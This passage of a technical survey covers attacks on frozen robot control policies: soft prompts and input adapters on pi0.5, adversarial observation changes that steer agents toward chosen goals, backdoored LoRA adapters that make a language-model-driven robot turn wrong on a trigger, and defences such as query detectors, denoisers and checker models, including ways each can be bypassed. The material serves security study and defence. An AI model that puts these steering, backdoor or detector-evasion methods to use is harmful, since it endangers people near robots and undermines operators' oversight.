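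The condition changes for other kinds of policy. If the policy is partly random, the adapter has to match probability distributions over actions. If the policy remembers earlier observations, the adapter has to find a whole sequence of inputs that leads to the wanted actions. Some robot policies output a block of successive movements at once. The policy must then be able to produce the whole wanted block, which is a much stronger requirement than being able to produce each movement for some input. A real adapter is also a small trained network, so it may fail to find the required h even where one exists.

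A simple controller shows how little has to change. Let s be the position of a cart on a track, and let the action a be its velocity:

a = clip(−2s, −1, 1).

The function clip cuts off anything below −1 or above 1. To the right of 0 the velocity is negative and to the left it is positive, so the cart always returns to 0 and stops there. Now put the adapter h(s) = s − 3 in front, which gives

a = clip(−2(s − 3), −1, 1).

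If the cart is at 0, the controller receives −3 and drives the cart right at full speed until it reaches 2.5. The cart then slows down and settles at 3. A cart that starts at 5 moves left and also settles at 3. The controller steers as skilfully as before, but towards a different position.

No velocity in this example exceeds 1 in either direction, so a monitor that checks only the size of each action would flag nothing. Whether the cart causes harm depends on what is at position 3. The adapter can't make the cart travel at 1.5 because the controller never outputs that value. An input adapter is therefore better suited to harm that consists of ordinary actions in the wrong place or at the wrong time than to harm that needs more force than the policy ever uses.

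The example also shows that adding a fixed pattern to the input can redirect a linear controller, even though it can't reprogram a linear classifier. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if a linear model's output is u·x + v·p, where x is the data and p is the program, then p only adds a constant. It can shift every answer toward one label, but it can't change how the model processes x. Near its goal, the cart controller is linear, and the adapter also only adds a constant: −2(s − 3) = −2s + 6. But the controller acts repeatedly on the position that its own actions have produced, so a constant is enough to move the point where the cart comes to rest. For this reason, some policies may be easier to redirect than a classifier of similar complexity.

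A constant offset can't do everything that a full adapter can. For example, the adapter h(s) = −s makes the cart run away from 0 in whichever direction it is already displaced, which no constant offset can do. A fixed prefix is limited in a similar way. An adapter can choose a different replacement for each observation, but the same prefix w must give π([w; o]) = π*(o) for every observation o. The prefix has more freedom in one respect, because its vectors need not match anything a sensor could output, so it might produce actions that no real observation would. Petrov and colleagues' results suggest that it will mostly select among behaviours the policy has already learned. If so, a prefix would have much more to select from in a policy that follows hundreds of instructions than in one that only runs in one direction, like those in the locomotion study.

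### When the adapter does all the work

The reachability condition is easy to satisfy, and it can make a frozen policy look more dangerous than it is. The cart controller outputs every velocity between −1 and 1 for some position. So for any other controller a*(s) that stays in this range, the adapter

h(s) = −a*(s)/2

makes the frozen controller output exactly a*(s). An attacker could reproduce any behaviour at all within the speed limit this way. But the adapter now contains the complete harmful controller, and the frozen one only passes its decisions along. The attacker could connect a* to the motor directly and get the same result.

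Neekhara and colleagues encountered this problem with text. They rejected a translation network as the input transformation because training and running it would take about as much computation as a new classifier for the new task. A pretrained policy adds to an attacker's abilities only if the adapter is much simpler than the behaviour it brings about. The adapter h(s) = s − 3 meets this condition, because one number sets the goal and the controller supplies all the feedback.

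A fair experiment on a policy would therefore include two comparisons. The first uses an adapter of the same size to drive the motors directly, to find out how much of the skill was in the adapter. The second puts the adapter in front of a policy with random weights, to find out how much pretraining matters. The second comparison needs some care, because in the untrained image networks a few badly set averages had made pretraining look much more important than it was.

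Even an adapter that makes every decision itself is useful to someone attacking a sealed device, because it lets them control motors that accept no outside commands.

### Spotting the attacker's queries

An attacker without the weights has to learn from the model's responses, typically by sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the answers. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng and colleagues tested a defence that looks for these similar queries. It is called "stateful" because the provider keeps each account's past queries. A small network converts every image into a short list of numbers, and the detector raises an alarm when a new query's average distance from the 50 most similar ones on record falls below a threshold. The provider then blocks the account. The team set the threshold so that ordinary photographs in random order would cause false alarms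 about 0.1 per cent of the time.

An attacker would lose an account with each alarm, so the experiment cleared the detector's stored queries after every alarm and continued the attack. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next one, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. It raised between 83 and 97 per cent of that maximum. In the longest attack, 134,400 queries set off 2,266 alarms, so the attacker would have needed over two thousand accounts to finish.

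Preparing the program on a similar model first greatly reduced the number of queries the attack needed. In one skin-lesion test, queries fell from 43,680 to 4,680 and alarms from 805 to 78, while accuracy barely changed (79.4 against 78.7 per cent). The detector still raised 85 per cent of the possible alarms, but an attacker might easily afford to lose 78 accounts. Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it, and they assumed unlimited memory for past queries.

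A provider of robot policies would also have trouble using the detector, because it relies on honest users rarely sending near-identical inputs. That is reasonable for a photo service, but a robot's camera sends many almost identical frames every second, and a robot waiting for a part may send the same view for minutes. With the threshold from the photo experiments, the detector would probably flag honest users constantly. The provider would have to look for something more specific, such as observations that don't follow from the robot's previous actions.

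The method also works only if a host sees the queries, so it can't detect a search that an attacker runs on an open copy of the policy, and it has no effect on a deployer who runs the policy privately.

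## Soft prompts on the robot policy π0.5

The warning about adapters matters most for large robot policies, which few people could afford to train themselves. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple trained soft prompts for one of them, π0.5, without changing its weights. They did this for a harmless purpose, to learn whether their method for finding objects in images would also work on a robot.

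π0.5 has two parts. A vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and a second module, the action expert, generates the motor commands. The team tested it in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, where it controlled an arm on a mobile base. The three tasks were moving an object from the counter to a cabinet, turning on a tap and opening a drawer. The policy's pretraining had included RoboCasa data from this robot, but it still succeeded in only 5 per cent of attempts at each of the first two tasks and 30 per cent at the drawer.

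For each task, the team trained a prompt on ten demonstrations and tested it in 20 new scenes. They did this three times, with a different set of demonstrations each time, so each success rate comes from 60 trials. They tested all the methods in the same scenes.

### What the prompts achieved

| What the team trained | Where the change lies | Numbers trained | Pick-and-place | Tap | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
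| Nothing | None | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| 8 tokens in the vision-language model | Input | 16,384 | 1.7% | not run | not run |
| 16 tokens there and 16 in the action expert | Input of both parts | 49,152 | 23.3% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| The same 32 tokens, with training stopped early | Input of both parts | 49,152 | not run | not run | 45.0% |
| LoRA on the vision-language model | Weights | 19.6 million | 23.3% | 21.7% | 66.7% |
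| LoRA on both parts | Weights | 26.5 million | 26.7% | 26.7% | 78.3% |

At 16 bits per parameter, the 32 tokens take up 96 KB. On the two tasks that π0.5 could barely do, the tokens worked about as well as a LoRA with 400 times as many trained parameters.

Sixty trials leave a lot of uncertainty. The 23.3 per cent for pick-and-place represents 14 successes. A standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, the Wilson interval, has the limits

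(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Here it gives a range of roughly 14 to 35 per cent. For the unadapted policy, with 3 successes, the range is 2 to 14 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. But the prompt's lead over the better LoRA on the tap is only 19 successes against 16, which means very little.

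The formula also treats the 60 trials as independent, although they come from only three trained prompts. On pick-and-place, success rates for the three prompts ranged from 10 to 30 per cent. With 14 successes in total, that implies 2, 6 and 6 out of 20. Chance alone could produce that much variation, but three prompts are too few to show how much success depends on the training run.

### Why placement mattered

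Soft-prompt tokens placed only in the vision-language model succeeded in just one of 60 trials. The paper calls this version "prefix-only", although the tokens sat between the image and the instruction. Changing the number of tokens, the learning rate and the length of training did not make it work reliably.

Their explanation is that tokens on the vision-language side affect the robot's movement only indirectly. The action expert produces the movement, and π0.5 discards the vision-language model's own output, so these tokens can act only through the action expert's attention to that side. The training signal has to travel back along the same path. Tokens at the action expert's own input affect the movement directly, and adding them raised success from 1.7 to 23.3 per cent.

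The LoRA results complicate this explanation. One LoRA changed only the vision-language model, so it acted through the same indirect path, yet it also succeeded in 23.3 per cent of the pick-and-place trials. Changes made through that path can evidently be enough to alter what the robot does. A LoRA can alter how every layer processes the whole image, while a few extra tokens can change much less. The team didn't test tokens in the action expert alone, so the tokens on the vision-language side may have contributed little or nothing.

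Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MAP-VLA*, had some success with the vision-language side alone, using a frozen π0. They divided each task into stages and trained a set of vectors for each stage. Instead of inserting extra tokens, they added these vectors to the embedded image and instruction, so the change reached every position in the sequence. During a task, their system compares the robot's recent movements with recorded demonstrations to work out which stage it has reached. It then computes one action with the trained vectors and one without, and combines them:

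a = α·a_prompt + (1 − α)·a_base.

The weight α rises when a_prompt is closer than a_base to what the demonstrator did next. On ten long simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 76.4 to 83.4 per cent, with some improvement on every task. On a real robot, the largest gain was 25 percentage points. Some of the improvement may come from the stored demonstrations, which the method still uses while the robot works. Even so, the result makes it hard to accept that a prompt must always enter the action module.

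### Why the team call the prompt an override

On the drawer task, the 32 tokens lowered success from 30.0 to 21.7 per cent, while both LoRAs more than doubled it. The prompt had fitted the ten demonstrations as closely as on the other tasks, so the training had not simply failed. The team think a soft prompt makes one fixed change to the input, which shifts the policy's behaviour everywhere. If the policy already fails at a task almost every time, the shift can't lower its success much. If it is already fairly good, the shift replaces a broadly trained skill with one copied from ten examples. LoRA makes corrections at every layer and can leave more of the original behaviour in place. The team therefore describe a soft prompt as a "few-shot *override* of a frozen policy".

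The drop from 18 successes to 13 could easily be chance. The gap between 13 successes with the prompt and 40 or 47 with LoRA is much less likely to be chance. Stopping the training at 750 of 2,000 steps raised the prompt's score to 27 successes (45.0 per cent), which supports the idea that the full training went too far. But the team chose that stopping point using one of the three runs counted in the result, so the 45.0 per cent is probably somewhat too high.

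Changing the input to a competent policy doesn't have to make the policy worse. In Li and colleagues' experiment, π0 already succeeded at about three quarters of the tasks, and their method still improved it. Perhaps this is because the method still gives some weight to the unprompted action whenever the prompted action departs from the demonstration.

On the drawer task, the override pushed the policy away from what it would otherwise do, but this only made it worse at its assigned task. The gains on the other two tasks are better evidence that someone with harmful aims could redirect the policy, because there the prompt made it do a specific thing more often.

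### Prompts made from demonstrations

Prompt tuning for control began with much smaller policies. *Prompt-Tuning Decision Transformer with Preference Ranking* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one behind LoRA) used a decision transformer, which treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. The transformer predicts the next action from recent observations and actions and the reward still to be collected. The pretrained policy also took a prompt of five steps from a demonstration, which indicated the task.

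The tuning method added random noise to the prompt's numbers, ranked the variants by how well the policy performed, and moved the prompt toward the better ones. It needed no gradients from inside the policy and adjusted only about 0.03 per cent as many numbers as full fine-tuning. The average score on four groups of simulated tasks rose by about 1 per cent, from 445.3 to 450.3. Full fine-tuning reached 450.0, but it was not a demanding standard because it barely improved the policy either.

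Having a prompt at all made a much larger difference. A version of the policy without prompts averaged about 45. (The paper prints 181.8, but that is the sum of the four scores, not their average.) When the task was to make a simulated cheetah run in a given direction, the policy scored 934.6 with an untuned prompt, while the version without prompts scored −46.2, presumably because it had no input indicating the direction. The prompt clearly determined the policy's goal here, but the designers had trained the policy to take its goal from the prompt. Anyone who controls such a prompt can choose among the trained goals by supplying a different demonstration, without any tuning.

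Tuning also did not make up for a poor starting prompt. In a task that penalised the cheetah for running at the wrong speed, prompts that started from expert demonstrations ended with penalties of about 41 to 42, while prompts that started from random ones ended at about 50. Hu and colleagues did not test larger policies or more complex environments.

### Changing the inputs of a frozen skill

A soft prompt stays the same throughout a task, whereas a module that reacts to each situation can do more. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, started with a frozen skill that could move one cube to a target position. They trained two networks around it so that it could arrange many cubes. One network picks the next cube. The other, the warping policy, takes in that cube's surroundings and edits the numbers that enter and leave the skill.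 At every control step, it replaces each number z with

z̃ = mz + o.

With m = 1 and o = 0, the number passes through unchanged, and with m = 0, the network replaces it with o. These numbers include the target position, the cube's position, the joint positions and the motor commands. The team trained both networks by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for placing cubes. They needed to know what each input meant, but they didn't use the skill's weights or gradients.

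On a simulated gantry robot with three sliding axes, the skill alone built the tower in 97 per cent of scenes with one cube, 17 per cent with two and none with three. With the added networks, which were trained on scenes of up to seven cubes, it succeeded in 95 per cent of scenes with twenty cubes and 48 per cent with thirty. A simulated Panda arm succeeded in only 75 per cent of scenes with six cubes. A physical Panda arm brought all five cubes to their places in 8 of 10 runs, but let go of the last cube in only 5.

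Most of the benefit came from editing the inputs. In tests on three kinds of arrangement, editing only the inputs gave an average success rate of 81 per cent, against 82 per cent for editing both inputs and outputs. Editing only the outputs had failed by the time arrangements reached ten cubes. The input edits also worked better when they could change during an episode. When the network chose them at the start and then held them fixed, success on ten-cube towers fell from 98 to 60 per cent, even though the output edits could still vary.

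Mattes and colleagues also trained a network that had the same view of the scene as the added networks but controlled the motors directly, without the frozen skill. It never completed a task, even with one cube. This suggests that the skill contributed a great deal, but the direct network used a different learning algorithm, which could also explain its failure. The added networks still needed substantial training, which took 500 million simulated steps and up to ten hours on a data-centre processor.

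### What this means for misuse

The π0.5 experiment shows that a 96 KB file can noticeably change which tasks a large policy performs. However, all four teams trained for ordinary tasks, such as turning on a tap, and none measured a harmful goal, so it is an inference that such a file could make a robot hurt somebody. The experiments also provide little evidence about movements the policy has never learned. π0.5 had already trained on RoboCasa data, so the prompt may have brought out skills the policy already had. In the same paper's image experiments, neither soft prompts nor LoRA could make a general model find objects in medical images. Both scored at most 1 out of 100, while a specialised detector scored 35.3.

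A success rate of 23.3 per cent is low for a product, but it may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.233)¹⁰ ≈ 0.93.

The low rate is more of an obstacle when the first failed attempt would alert the victim or break the robot.

A harmful deployer who holds the weights would probably still choose LoRA, which was about as good as the soft prompt on two tasks and far better on the third. The prompt's small size saves little memory during training. In the image experiments, training a soft prompt on four examples at a time took about as much memory as training a rank-16 LoRA on one. A deployer might not need an adapter at all, since π0.5 accepts written instructions. An adapter becomes useful when the policy performs the instruction badly or its developer has trained it to refuse. None of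 these experiments included a policy that refused anything.

The π0.5 result is less useful to someone who can only supply observations to a sealed robot. The successful prompt required inserting tokens inside the policy, at the input of the action expert, which ordinary camera images can't do. Mattes and colleagues' method is closer to what such a person could do, but it operated on a list of numbers with known meanings, including the target position. Changing a target position is much easier than finding camera images that have the same effect.

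A prompt trained on an open model works less reliably on a closed one when the two are different versions. In the image experiments, the Carnegie Mellon and Apple team moved prompts to a newer version of the same model family without retraining them. The prompts raised scores on 13 datasets and lowered them on 7. On average, they closed about a sixth of the gap between the new model's unprompted score and the prompts' score on the original model. A provider that updates its closed model could therefore weaken a prompt trained on the open one without knowing the prompt exists.

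Researchers disagree about whether these methods carry risks of their own. Przystupa and colleagues warned about input adapters specifically. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* names surveillance as a general risk of object detection in its ethics statement, but identifies no further risk specific to soft prompts. Mattes and colleagues mention that people could build robot manipulation into harmful systems, but deny that their method makes this worse. The π0.5 team could test the question with few changes to their experiment. They could demonstrate a harmless stand-in for a forbidden action, such as putting an object where the instruction says not to, and count how often the robot performs that action with the soft prompt, with a LoRA and with a plain written request.

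## Steering trained policies by altering what they observe

Researchers trained soft prompts for π0.5 and similar policies to help the robot do its assigned job. Security researchers have tested something closer to the misuse in the warning. In their experiments, an attacker who does not run the policy picks a goal that its operator never set and pursues it by altering what the policy observes, while the weights stay fixed. The goals were harmless stand-ins, such as closing a window that a robot had learned to open, so the experiments show that an attacker can control a policy but not that the attacker can make it cause harm, which remains an inference.

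### Video games

The first attacks only made policies fail. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that small changes to the screen image could disrupt trained policies in four Atari games, where the policy uses that image to choose which button to press.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) altered the images that game-playing agents saw so that the agents would press the buttons leading to a chosen future state of the game. For targets up to about 40 steps away, they succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of five games. They generated the targets by pressing random buttons from the current position, so the targets were all reachable but not chosen to hurt the agent. The attack did worse in the other two games because it relied on predicting how the game would unfold, and enemies in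 those games appear at random.

An attacker can also use another policy's decisions instead of planning. In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) made one trained agent follow the moves of a second, stronger agent in three Atari games. The attacker could read the first agent's weights but alter only the newest of the four images on which that agent bases each move. More than 99 per cent of the first agent's moves matched the stronger agent's, and its score rose to the same level.

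They checked the score because matching most of the moves turned out not to be enough. At one setting, 85 per cent of the moves matched, yet the score never reached the stronger agent's. Some arithmetic makes this less surprising. If each move matched independently, the chance of ten correct moves in a row would be

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20, compared with 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

So an attack that controls most individual actions may still fail to produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

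Hussenot and colleagues also attacked agents with random weights, and these were easier to control than trained ones. Comparing trained and random agents is one of the two comparisons needed to tell whether an attack uses a frozen policy's skill, and this attack clearly did not. The stronger agent made every decision, and the frozen one only had to produce each of a few actions when shown the right image.

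### Robot arms and chosen behaviours

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, attacked simulated robot arms, whose actions are continuous movements and not button presses. They trained a network that changes each observation s before the frozen policy reads it, so that the policy computes

a = π(s + εΔ(s)),

where Δ(s) is the network's output, with no entry larger than 1 in size, and ε limits the change. Without that limit, this would have the same form as the input adapter in the locomotion study that added a learned correction to the observation.

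Each policy had learned a single task, such as opening a drawer or locking a door. The attacker wanted the arm to move an object to a place far from the intended one in eight settings, and to do the opposite of its trained task in eight others. Success rates ranged from 72.5 to 99 per cent and averaged 88 per cent, while random changes to the observations produced the attacker's chosen behaviour at most 5.5 per cent of the time. Some results varied a lot between runs, and one of the two lowest averages had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

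The attacker in this experiment specifies the goal by picking, from pairs of short recordings, the one closer to what they want. This could make a targeted attack practical for someone who can recognise a behaviour but can't program it. However, the experiment used a script that always picked correctly, and each setting needed between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. A person would get tired and make mistakes, which might make the attack less effective.

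Bai and colleagues also attacked decision transformers, the sequence-based policies that Hu and colleagues had tuned with prompts. The attack made a simulated cheetah run backwards and a two-legged walker balance on one foot. The team's images show that the attack can produce these behaviours, but not how reliably.

### A person at the controls

*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that lets a person steer a trained policy in real time. The targets were diffusion policies that plan movements from camera images. The attacker has full knowledge of the model and can overlay a pattern on part of each camera frame, but can't alter the weights, the training data or the robot's position readings.

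The team prepared four patterns for each task in advance, one for each direction. During a trial, the operator watched the robot and held down a key to apply the matching pattern. When the operator released the key, the policy went back to its original task. Four researchers served as operators, and each ran ten trials per task, trying to bring the robot or the object it was moving to a target other than the policy's own.

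| Task | Setting | Policy's own goal, no attack | Imitation attack | Human operators | Shifts in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Simulation | 10 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 98.5 to 99.2% |
| Delivering a package by drone | Simulation | 10 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 99.5 to 100% |
| Moving through rooms | Simulation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 65.8 to 70.3% |
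| Moving along a corridor | Physical wheeled robot | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 74.5 to 97.3% |

The operators succeeded in all 160 trials. For a single task, 40 successes in 40 trials give a 95 per cent Wilson interval for the success rate with a lower bound of about 91 per cent. However, the operators were researchers and may have been better at this than an outsider would be.

The last column gives the share of recorded observations, in a separate test, for which a pattern shifted the planned movement in the intended direction. The ranges cover three methods of generating actions. Chance would give about 50 per cent, so the patterns for moving through rooms were unreliable, yet the operators still reached every target.

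They could do so because they saw each error and corrected it. Suppose that a key press moves the robot one step the right way with probability 0.7 and one step the wrong way with probability 0.3. The average progress per press is

0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 steps,

so 50 presses would bring the robot about 20 steps closer. Real movements are not this tidy, but the team's own test on the block-pushing task supports the explanation. When they held one pattern constant, the agent drifted further and further off course over 150 steps. When an operator could switch patterns, the drift stayed small.

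### Why imitation failed

The simpler attack in the table, which never worked, tried to make the frozen policy act as if its goal were somewhere else. The team determined which actions the policy would take with the goal moved, then looked for an image change that would produce them.

The reason is that the block-pushing policy had learned from demonstrations with a single fixed goal. When the team moved the goal, without any attack, the policy failed in all 40 trials and planned nearly the same movements wherever the goal was. The attack was therefore copying a policy that had not learned to push the block to a different goal.

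Yin and colleagues' conclusion that matching a target policy is fundamentally unsuited to this kind of attack seems too strong. Hussenot and colleagues got their agent to match a separately trained policy, and Bai and colleagues also trained a separate policy as the model for the wanted behaviour. The 0 of 40 result is good evidence against using the frozen policy as its own teacher, but a harmful deployer could train a competent teacher or record demonstrations.

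### How much access the attacker needed

To take over the agent, the team inserted the patterns digitally into the camera stream, so a real attacker would first have to break into the robot's software or its data connection. The team leave physical patterns and attacks without knowledge of the weights to future work. Operators also had less control when the pattern covered less of the image. With a smaller pattern, they could still steer the agent but found it difficult to push the block to the target, and with the smallest one they could not steer at all.

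Attacks that need less access have mostly disrupted policies rather than steered them. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed patches that an attacker could place in front of the camera. To prepare them, the attacker needs the weights of the model's image and text encoders, but not the rest of the model. In simulation, the patches made robots fail at their tasks much more often but did not make them take any particular action.

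An attacker with no access to the weights might develop the attack on another policy and then transfer it. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy* (2025) tested this with policies trained to imitate demonstrations. On a simulated task with a can, changes made for a diffusion policy cut a simpler policy's success to 1 per cent, compared with 72 per cent under random changes. On a lifting task, the same transfer left success at 93 per cent. These figures measure only failure, and steering through a stand-in model is probably harder because the second policy has to make a specific movement, not just any wrong one. Hussenot and colleagues got some targeted control this way in a preliminary test, but their stand-ins were four agents trained with the same algorithm as the victim.

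### What carries over to input adapters

All the targeted attacks kept the policy's weights fixed, changed only its input, and were judged by progress toward a goal the attacker had chosen. Przystupa and colleagues' warning depends on this combination, but their own experiments did not include an attacker-chosen goal. These results are strong evidence that an attacker can make a frozen policy pursue goals its makers did not train into it.

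*RAT* is the closest match to an input adapter, because a trained network rewrites every observation and nobody steers during the run. The takeover study is closer to real robots because it used camera images and a physical machine, but a person chose each direction. A program that knows the robot's position and the target could presumably press the keys instead. Together, the patterns and the program would be an input adapter, though Yin and colleagues did not test this combination.

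A harmful deployer wouldn't face the limits on how much the image can change, so the experiments probably understate how much control a deployer would have, but they may overstate what the deployer would gain. In the takeover study, a person supplied the judgement and steered awkwardly through the policy. On the physical robot, the policy only chose the next point to drive to, and ordinary software turned that into wheel speeds. Someone who owns such a robot could steer it directly with a joystick instead. Neither the games nor the takeover trials tested whether a frozen policy can give a deployer a skill they lack, such as grasping an unfamiliar object. The robot arm policies in *RAT* may have contributed some skill, but Bai and colleagues did not compare their attack with a network of the same size that controlled the arm directly.

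An outsider who can control a system is a serious threat even if they can't make use of the policy's skills. Someone who can fly a delivery drone wherever they choose has stolen it, whether they or the trained policy does the piloting.

### Cleaning the observations

Detecting an attack may not be enough to stop it. Hussenot and colleagues point out that an agent may have to keep choosing actions after it notices an attack. A drone in the air, for example, cannot stop acting the way a robot arm on a bench usually can.

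In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) tried to repair altered observations before they reached the policy. They trained one network, the detector, to recognise normal sequences of observations and another, the denoiser, to estimate the true observation from an altered one. When the detector finds an anomaly, the policy receives the denoiser's estimate. The policy's weights stay fixed, so the defence is itself a kind of input adapter, trained to undo an attacker's changes.

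The team tested it on ten policies for five simulated walking and running robots, using four kinds of attack. One humanoid policy normally earned a reward of about 5,500. The attacks reduced this to between 420 and 585, and the defence restored it to between 4,042 and 5,130. The defence was weakest for a four-legged robot's policy, which recovered only 1,042 of its usual reward of about 5,700 under one of the attacks. Without an attack, the defended policies kept at least 91 per cent of their normal reward.

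Xiong and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to both networks. At worst, the policy's reward fell 28 per cent from the level the defence had previously preserved, to about 2,530. That was still four times what the policy had earned under the original attack without a defence.

The 28 per cent figure is probably too optimistic, though. In 23 of the 40 tests, the reward was higher when the attacker knew about the defence. Extra knowledge can't weaken the best attack available, because the attacker could always ignore it and repeat the old attack. The team suggest that fooling the detector and the policy at once is difficult, partly because the defence contains randomness. That is plausible, but it means their attacks were not the strongest possible, and a better attacker might do more damage.

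It is also unclear how well the method would have worked against the takeover. All four attacks tested aimed to lower the reward, not to reach a specific goal chosen by the attacker. The observations were lists of 11 to 376 numbers, which are much easier to reconstruct than camera images. Yin and colleagues suggest defences such as looking for anomalies in the camera stream, but did not test any.

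### Training the policy to resist

Robust training changes the weights instead. A common version, ATLA, alternates between training the policy and training an attacker against it. Xiong and colleagues compared ATLA with their own defence and found the two roughly equal under attack. Their defence earned a higher average reward for six of the ten policies and a higher worst-case reward for five. Without an attack, ATLA's policies earned less than those using their defence in nine of the ten comparisons. ATLA also exposes the robot to attacks during training, which could damage a physical machine.

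Bai and colleagues used their own attack for robust training, with uneven results. Under the *RAT* attack, the better of their two methods scored 874 on the door-locking task, while ATLA scored 469. On a tap-closing task, the corresponding scores were 1,369 and 1,362. These scores measure how well the policy still did its original job, not how often the attacker obtained the behaviour they wanted, which matters more for a targeted attack.

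For vision-language-action models, Xu and colleagues retrained only the visual encoder, which turns camera images into vectors. They trained it to produce nearly the same vectors with and without a patch in view, while staying close to the original encoder on clean images. This made OpenVLA, the model most vulnerable to their attack, more resistant to both their own patches and earlier ones. Those attacks were also designed to make the robot fail rather than to steer it. An encoder less affected by patches should make steering harder too, but these results don't show that it does.

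### Why a harmful deployer can ignore these defences

All these methods protect an operator who wants protection. A harmful deployer with a private copy of the policy can simply delete the detector and the denoiser. They could also leave both running and insert the adapter h after the cleaning step d, so that the policy computes

a = π(h(d(o))).

The cleaning network would then see only genuine observations and find nothing wrong.

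Robustness trained into the weights is slightly harder for the deployer to remove, because they would have to retrain the model or find an earlier copy. But they may not need to remove it, since training against small changes to the input may do little against changes with no size limit. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed an image classifier despite its adversarial training.

If the deployer rents the policy, the provider can run the detector on its own servers, where the customer can't remove it. But honest customers also use input adapters, to fit the policy to a new body or camera, and their observations may look just as unusual. A detector strict enough to block every unfamiliar input would block these customers too, while a looser one might let a harmful adapter through, because the provider can't tell from an altered observation what the customer wants the robot to do. The provider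 could judge that better from the robot's actions.

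## Malicious adapters supplied to robot builders

A malicious supplier doesn't need access to the robot or its camera, because the user installs the harmful module. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, tested this on a small wheeled robot controlled by a language model. The supplier in their experiment published a LoRA adapter, which changed the model's weights rather than its input. The experiment shows that a supplier can control a robot, but the attacker only made it turn the wrong way, so serious harm remains an inference.

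### From a typed instruction to a wrong turn

The robot's software had three parts. The first passed on the user's typed instruction, such as a request to move forward. The second was a language model with the adapter loaded, which translated the instruction into a structured command giving a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration. The third converted that command into a message for ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, to drive the wheels. In the basic version, nothing after the language model checked the command against the user's instruction.

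In this scenario, a system integrator uses an adapter that they believe is an ordinary one for turning instructions into robot commands. It does that job but also contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until the input meets a condition the supplier chose. The supplier has no contact with the robot after publishing the file, so the backdoor activates only if the integrator unwittingly gives the robot an input that meets the condition.

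Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested the attack on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in simulation and on a physical robot car. They counted it as successful only if the robot turned left when the user had asked for some other movement. It succeeded about 83 per cent of the time on average. Before the tampering, the robot had followed almost every instruction correctly, so it would rarely have turned left by mistake. They don't report how many trials the average is based on, so its precision is hard to judge.

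With the backdoor dormant, the robot still followed more than 93 per cent of instructions correctly. A careful builder might notice the small drop, but not reliably. At exactly 93 per cent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 20 test instructions would be

0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23,

and a builder who saw one or two would probably put them down to the usual unreliability of language models.

In another version of the attack, the backdoor changed the model's intermediate description of the movement, but the robot usually still did what the user asked. Harmful text from a model is therefore weak evidence of harmful movement. This matters for adapter screening, which researchers have mostly tested on models that only produce text.

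The experiment used LoRA, which in effect changes the weights, so it shows the danger of shared adapters in general rather than of prefixes, which Petrov and colleagues found to be more limited. A prefix might also be able to hide a behaviour like this one, but these results don't show that it can.

### A second model as a check

Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tested a defence. A second language model read the user's instruction and the proposed command, and blocked the command if the two disagreed. The attack's success rate fell from 83 to about 20 per cent, with little effect on ordinary instructions. The time from instruction to movement rose from under one second to eight or nine. (These times leave out one of the four models, whose speed varied too much after fine-tuning.)

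A forward movement in the examples lasts one second, so the user waits eight or nine times as long as the robot moves. That delay may be tolerable for a robot that runs occasional errands, but not for one that must react to people walking past. A smaller checking model would be faster, but in preliminary tests, models with about 3 billion parameters gave inconsistent verdicts.

The robot in this experiment only had to move forward, move backward, turn left or turn right. A few lines of ordinary code could have checked almost instantly whether the sign of the speed matched the word "forward". A language model is more useful as a checker when instructions are open-ended, such as "tidy the bench", but it is also harder to judge whether a particular movement fits such an instruction, so the defence might let through more than 20 per cent of attacks.

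### Probing the behaviour and scanning the weights

Checking an adapter before installing it adds no delay while the robot is running. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compared two ways to do this, using adapters that turned a small language model into a filter that labels incoming text as an attack or as harmless. The backdoored adapters let attacks through when the text contained a hidden phrase. One of them let through every attack containing the phrase but scored 95.7 per cent on the ordinary test, the same as a clean adapter, so a user could not have detected the backdoor from accuracy alone.

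Behavioural probing adds many phrases to the test inputs and looks for any that change the adapter's answers. Lelle measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On a set of 34 adapters, probing scored 1 when the probes included phrases related to the backdoor's hidden phrase. Without related phrases, probing scored about 0.92 and caught 83 to 87 per cent of the backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. The same alarm thresholds worked on a larger model and on one from a different family.

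The weakness of probing is that the user doesn't know which phrases to try. Backdoors responded to some phrases related to the hidden one but mostly not to others that a person would consider just as similar. When Lelle switched to a different hidden phrase, one of the detector's two statistics failed completely.

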